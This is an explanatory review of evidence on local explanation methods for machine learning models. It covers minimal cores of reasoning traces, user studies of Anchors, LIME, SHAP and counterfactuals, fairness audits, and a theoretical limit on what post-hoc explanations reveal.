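Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) treats each written step as a feature and looks for a small set that preserves the answer. It also defines a stricter test that requires the probabilities of all possible answers to stay nearly the same. The search repeatedly deletes the step whose removal does the least harm, and stops when no single deletion would preserve the answer. For $T$ steps, this takes on the order of $T^2$ checks.

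Across six sets of problems, the search removed 46 percent of the steps on average, and the model kept its original answer in 86 percent of cases. For GPT-5 on school-level arithmetic, the search cut the average from 9.8 steps to 3.8, and the model kept its answer in 96 percent of cases. For a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the search cut the average from 10.2 steps to 6.7, and the model kept its answer in 77 percent of cases. Stronger models may need fewer written steps because they can infer the missing ones.

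The 86 percent is surprising because the search is supposed to delete a step only if the answer survives, so with consistent checks every answer should have survived. Random variation between runs could explain the difference, in which case some deletions that seemed safe were not.

Chowdhury and Manocha test what the model does when it reads a shortened version of its own reasoning. They don't claim that the remaining steps reveal the model's internal computation, and it may have reached the original answer in some other way. The shortened reasoning led models from other families to the same answer 85 percent of the time, which suggests that much of its effect comes from the content of the steps and not from anything peculiar to the model that wrote them.

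## What do these explanations help people do?

People may want an explanation to predict how a model will treat new inputs, find its faults, check whether it relies on factors such as race or sex, or decide whether to accept a single prediction. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. For example, a rule that lets someone predict 95 percent of a bank's loan decisions may not help a loan officer notice that a particular decision is wrong.

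### Predicting the model's answers

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors mainly by how well its explanations helped users predict the model's output. The first users were simulated by simple programs that applied the explanation for one input to unseen rows of the same table. With an anchor, the program predicted only for rows that satisfied the rule, so its accuracy was the same as the anchors' precision on real rows, 93 to 100 percent. With LIME, the program applied the feature weights to every row, however different from the original input, and was right 66 to 81 percent of the time.

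That comparison favours anchors, because only the anchors program could skip rows. The researchers also let the LIME program skip any row where the linear model's probability fell below a cutoff, which they tuned until LIME was as precise as the anchors. LIME then covered more rows in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and anchors covered more in the other four. But a real user couldn't have tuned the cutoff, because that required the answers for the test rows, and the best value ranged from 67 to 91 percent. An anchor needs no cutoff, because the rule shows where it applies.

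The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. For each of two tabular datasets, they looked at ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new people. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. They also predicted a model's answers to questions about two pictures, before and after seeing explanations. The researchers told them to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the percentage of predictions that were right, and the second is the percentage of cases in which participants made a prediction.

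| Task | No explanation | One LIME | One anchor | Two LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 / 79.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 100.0 / 43.1 | 89.9 / 78.5 | 87.4 / 62.3 |
| Reoffending | 83.1 / 63.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 72.9 / 63.1 | 95.8 / 45.4 |
| First picture | 61.5 / 39.8 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 93.0 / 31.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Second picture | 68.4 / 30.8 | 76.3 / 54.2 | 98.9 / 27.3 | not tested | not tested |

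On the first picture, a LIME explanation made people more willing to predict but slightly less accurate than they had been without one. With anchors, people predicted less often but were nearly always right. They were also faster. On the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 participants said they preferred anchors.

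Multiplying the two figures in a cell gives roughly the share of all cases that people predicted correctly. For the first picture, that share was 41 percent with LIME and 30 percent with an anchor, but people were confidently wrong in 30 percent of cases with LIME and only 2 percent with an anchor. Anchors are clearly better here if confident mistakes do serious harm. They had no such advantage with two explanations on the income data, where both groups were wrong in about 8 percent of cases, and the LIME group was right in 71 percent and the anchor group in 54 percent.

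Part of the problem is that one or two anchors apply to few inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing a set of anchors that together apply to as many inputs as possible. For one model that predicts reoffending, a single anchor covered 4.8 percent of cases on average, but ten well-chosen ones covered about half. They tested this approach only with simulated users.

### A stricter test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found much less benefit. They tested five explanation methods, including Anchors and LIME, on film reviews and income data, with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the other test, they saw an input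 with its prediction and predicted the model's output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on reviews and 5.0 points on income data, but neither gain was statistically significant, as both had margins of error of about 9 points. LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points on the income data, but by only 1.0 point on reviews.

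Differences in design help explain why these results are less favourable than those from 2018. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every input, so people couldn't skip the cases that a rule didn't cover. They chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so people couldn't do well by guessing the true label. Because participants had already seen the same examples without explanations, any improvement was less likely to come from the examples themselves.

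Requiring people to answer every time probably matters most for Anchors. Suppose people can predict 71 percent of outputs without help, and anchors raise this to 97 percent for the fifth of inputs they cover but don't help with the rest. Overall accuracy would then rise by about 5 points, which is what Hase and Bansal measured on the income data. The two studies are therefore compatible, because anchors can make people very accurate where they apply without helping much overall. But Hase and Bansal had only about four participants for each combination of method and dataset, too few to rule out either a substantial benefit or no benefit.

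One example shows how a precise rule can fail to help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". This sentence doesn't contain "bittersweet", so the anchor gives no reason to expect either label. The right answer was negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people had seen explanations from the various methods. A contrast set would have been more relevant, because it identifies words whose replacement can change the label.

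Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. They found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings predicted the model's behavior more accurately. Approval from users, such as the invoice experts who reviewed CEM, is therefore weak evidence that they have learned from an explanation how the model behaves.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports an attempt to reproduce the income results with a trained program in place of people. After 16 training examples, the program predicted the model's output with 82.3 percent accuracy without explanations, 89.2 percent with anchors and 94.2 percent with LIME. The human averages were lower, at 70.7, 75.8 and 81.9 percent, but in the same order. However, the program received an explanation for each test input, which can give away the answer. Hase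 and Bansal deliberately avoided this, so the matching order supports their findings only modestly.

### Finding faults

The best-known fault that Anchors has exposed is in a system that answers questions about pictures. When the system answered "dog" to a question about an animal, the anchor was the single word "what", and the system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" The first answer was sensible, so the problem could not be seen from that answer alone.

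For the same picture, Ribeiro and colleagues also report that the system answered "white" to "What color is the wall?", so it doesn't answer "dog" to every question that begins with "what". The anchor's precision applies only to rewordings that swap individual words of the original question, and this shorter question isn't one of them. The rule also comes from one picture, so it doesn't show how the system behaves on pictures without dogs.

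Anchors can also provide evidence that a model works properly. In Portuguese, the translation of "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. When a translation system translated "This" in "This is the question we must address" as the feminine "Esta", the anchor was "this", "is" and "question". When "problem" replaced "question", the system used the masculine "Este", and the anchor included "problem". This suggests that the system had learned the grammatical rule, though someone who didn't know Portuguese couldn't have told from the anchors whether the pattern was correct.

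These examples show that anchors can reveal faults, but not how often. The method's inventors chose the examples and didn't test whether other people could find unknown faults faster with anchors than by trying different inputs.

### Auditing for unfair factors

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether people released from prison would be rearrested. One anchor for a prediction of rearrest was "male, black, one to five prior offences, not married, and crime not against property". They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

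Another anchor for the same model was "no prior offences, no prison violations, and crime not against property", which predicted no rearrest. An auditor who saw only this rule would have no reason to suspect that race or sex mattered, but a rule that omits race shows only that race rarely matters once the other conditions hold. Since one prediction can have several valid anchors, a company could also choose to show the one that looks most innocent.

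A rule that includes race is stronger evidence, but it still needs checking because Anchors sometimes adds unnecessary conditions. An auditor who can query the model can check by changing a person's race, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the prediction changes. If it does, race alone is a contrast set. This test is more direct than an anchor, though it misses discrimination through related features, such as a person's neighbourhood.

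It also matters whether people notice unfairness when they look at an explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 438 people, most of them not experts in machine learning. They all reviewed the same seven loan decisions, explained in one of six displays. The model that made the decisions strongly favoured men, approving 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women on test data. The table gives average scores for understanding the model, perceiving bias and trusting the model.

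| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (table of feature contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots (effect of changing one feature) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The model in this study was very unfair, so it was desirable for people to trust it less. People who saw anchors scored lowest on understanding and second-lowest on perceived bias, yet they trusted the model more than users of four of the other displays did. Across the study, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed more bias.

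But the test of understanding was poorly suited to Anchors. Two of its three questions asked which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. People can read the answers directly from feature weights, but not from a rule. Kaufman and colleagues also standardised the displays to list features in SHAP's order, so people didn't see exactly what each tool would normally produce. The results are good evidence that anchors don't make the influence of a feature such as sex obvious to non-experts, but they don't show that people misunderstand the rules.

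### Can one explanation reveal anything about the model?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make a more fundamental objection. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that might have produced a prediction, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Knowing the prediction narrows this class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give the same output for that input. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which the explanation is also valid. They call an explanation informative if

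$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Big].$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random inputs, and each $\sigma_i$ is a label of 1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip. The Rademacher complexity $R_n$ measures how well the best model in the class can match these random labels. An explanation is informative if the models consistent with it can't match random labels as well as the full class can.

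For anchors on decision trees, the answer depends on the precision and on the depth of the tree:

- An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and some coverage is informative, however deep the tree may be, because it rules out every tree that gives the covered inputs a different label.
- An anchor with a precision below 1 is uninformative if the tree can have any depth. Whatever labels the $n$ inputs have, a deep enough tree can match them by enclosing each input in a tiny region of its own. These regions barely affect the precision, and the tree can adjust its other predictions to make the precision exactly right.
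- If the depth has a known limit, an anchor with a precision below 1 is informative for large enough $n$, because the tree can't make enough tiny regions.

An anchor can help people predict what a model will do with a new input. If the input comes from the distribution used to measure precision and satisfies a rule with a precision of 0.95, the model gives the predicted label with a probability of 95 percent, whatever the model's depth. The simulated users in 2018 relied on this. Günther and colleagues conclude that one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. Their conclusion is too strong for anchors because their measure allows the tree to depend on the $n$ inputs, so the exceptions can fall exactly on those inputs, whereas in practice the model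 exists before the next input arrives.

But the result points to a problem for audits, because a rule's exceptions can all fall on one group. Suppose a rule predicts loan approval, and 4 percent of the applicants it covers belong to a minority group. The model could refuse all of them and approve everyone else, and the rule would still have a precision of 0.96. Anyone who used the rule to predict decisions would usually be right but would miss the discrimination.

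Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are suitable for auditing or for high-risk uses of AI. They cite in particular Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation. Their results suggest that a developer could make an anchor more useful by proving that it has no exceptions, though most anchors failed that test on four of the five datasets in the first audit.

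### Checking a single decision

An anchor identifies which features are enough for a model to make its recommendation. It doesn't show whether the recommendation is right, which is what a loan officer needs to know. For example, if the model wrongly approves nearly everyone with a high income, "high income" is a precise anchor for those mistakes.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested explanations on 288 people with little experience of loan decisions. Each person accepted or rejected eight applications and received a bonus for every correct decision. One group had no help from AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation each: an anchor with its precision and coverage, SHAP values, similar past cases, or counterfactuals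 (altered applications that would get a different prediction). The AI was wrong on three of the eight applications, so always following it was a poor strategy.

Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Counterfactuals showed some sign of a benefit ($p = 0.015$), but it did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01. A later exploratory analysis found stronger evidence that counterfactuals helped, but also suggested that they could confuse people when the AI was right.

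Twelve people called the anchors useful and easy to understand, and twelve said they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning. One complained that some rules contained more information than others, which made the choices harder. People were much more likely to follow the AI when its stated confidence was high, while the type of explanation had a less clear effect.

Other recent evidence on counterfactuals, which are closely related to CEM's pertinent negatives, is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a model's prediction to help estimate the true value for a case. Some also saw a counterfactual, given either as specific values or as ranges. Earlier studies had found that counterfactuals with specific values improved understanding or trust, but this experiment did not confirm those effects.

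The smallest change may not be the most useful one for people who want a different decision. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 crowd-workers which counterfactuals they preferred. The workers chose the one closest to the original input only 63.81 percent of the time. A refused applicant may find it easier to wait a year than to earn slightly more, even if the wait is the larger change by the model's measure of distance. CEM's search doesn't take such preferences into account.

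### Has anyone acted on them?

There is little evidence that these explanations have changed real decisions or led anyone to repair a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the reoffending model as a demonstration, using data about people released from prison in North Carolina, so there was no bail decision to change. They report the question-answering system's fault but no attempt to fix it. The invoice experts worked with data from a real company, but they rated CEM's explanations instead of using them to approve or block payments. Cau and Spano's participants made decisions about hypothetical loans, with a bonus of 12 pence for each correct answer.
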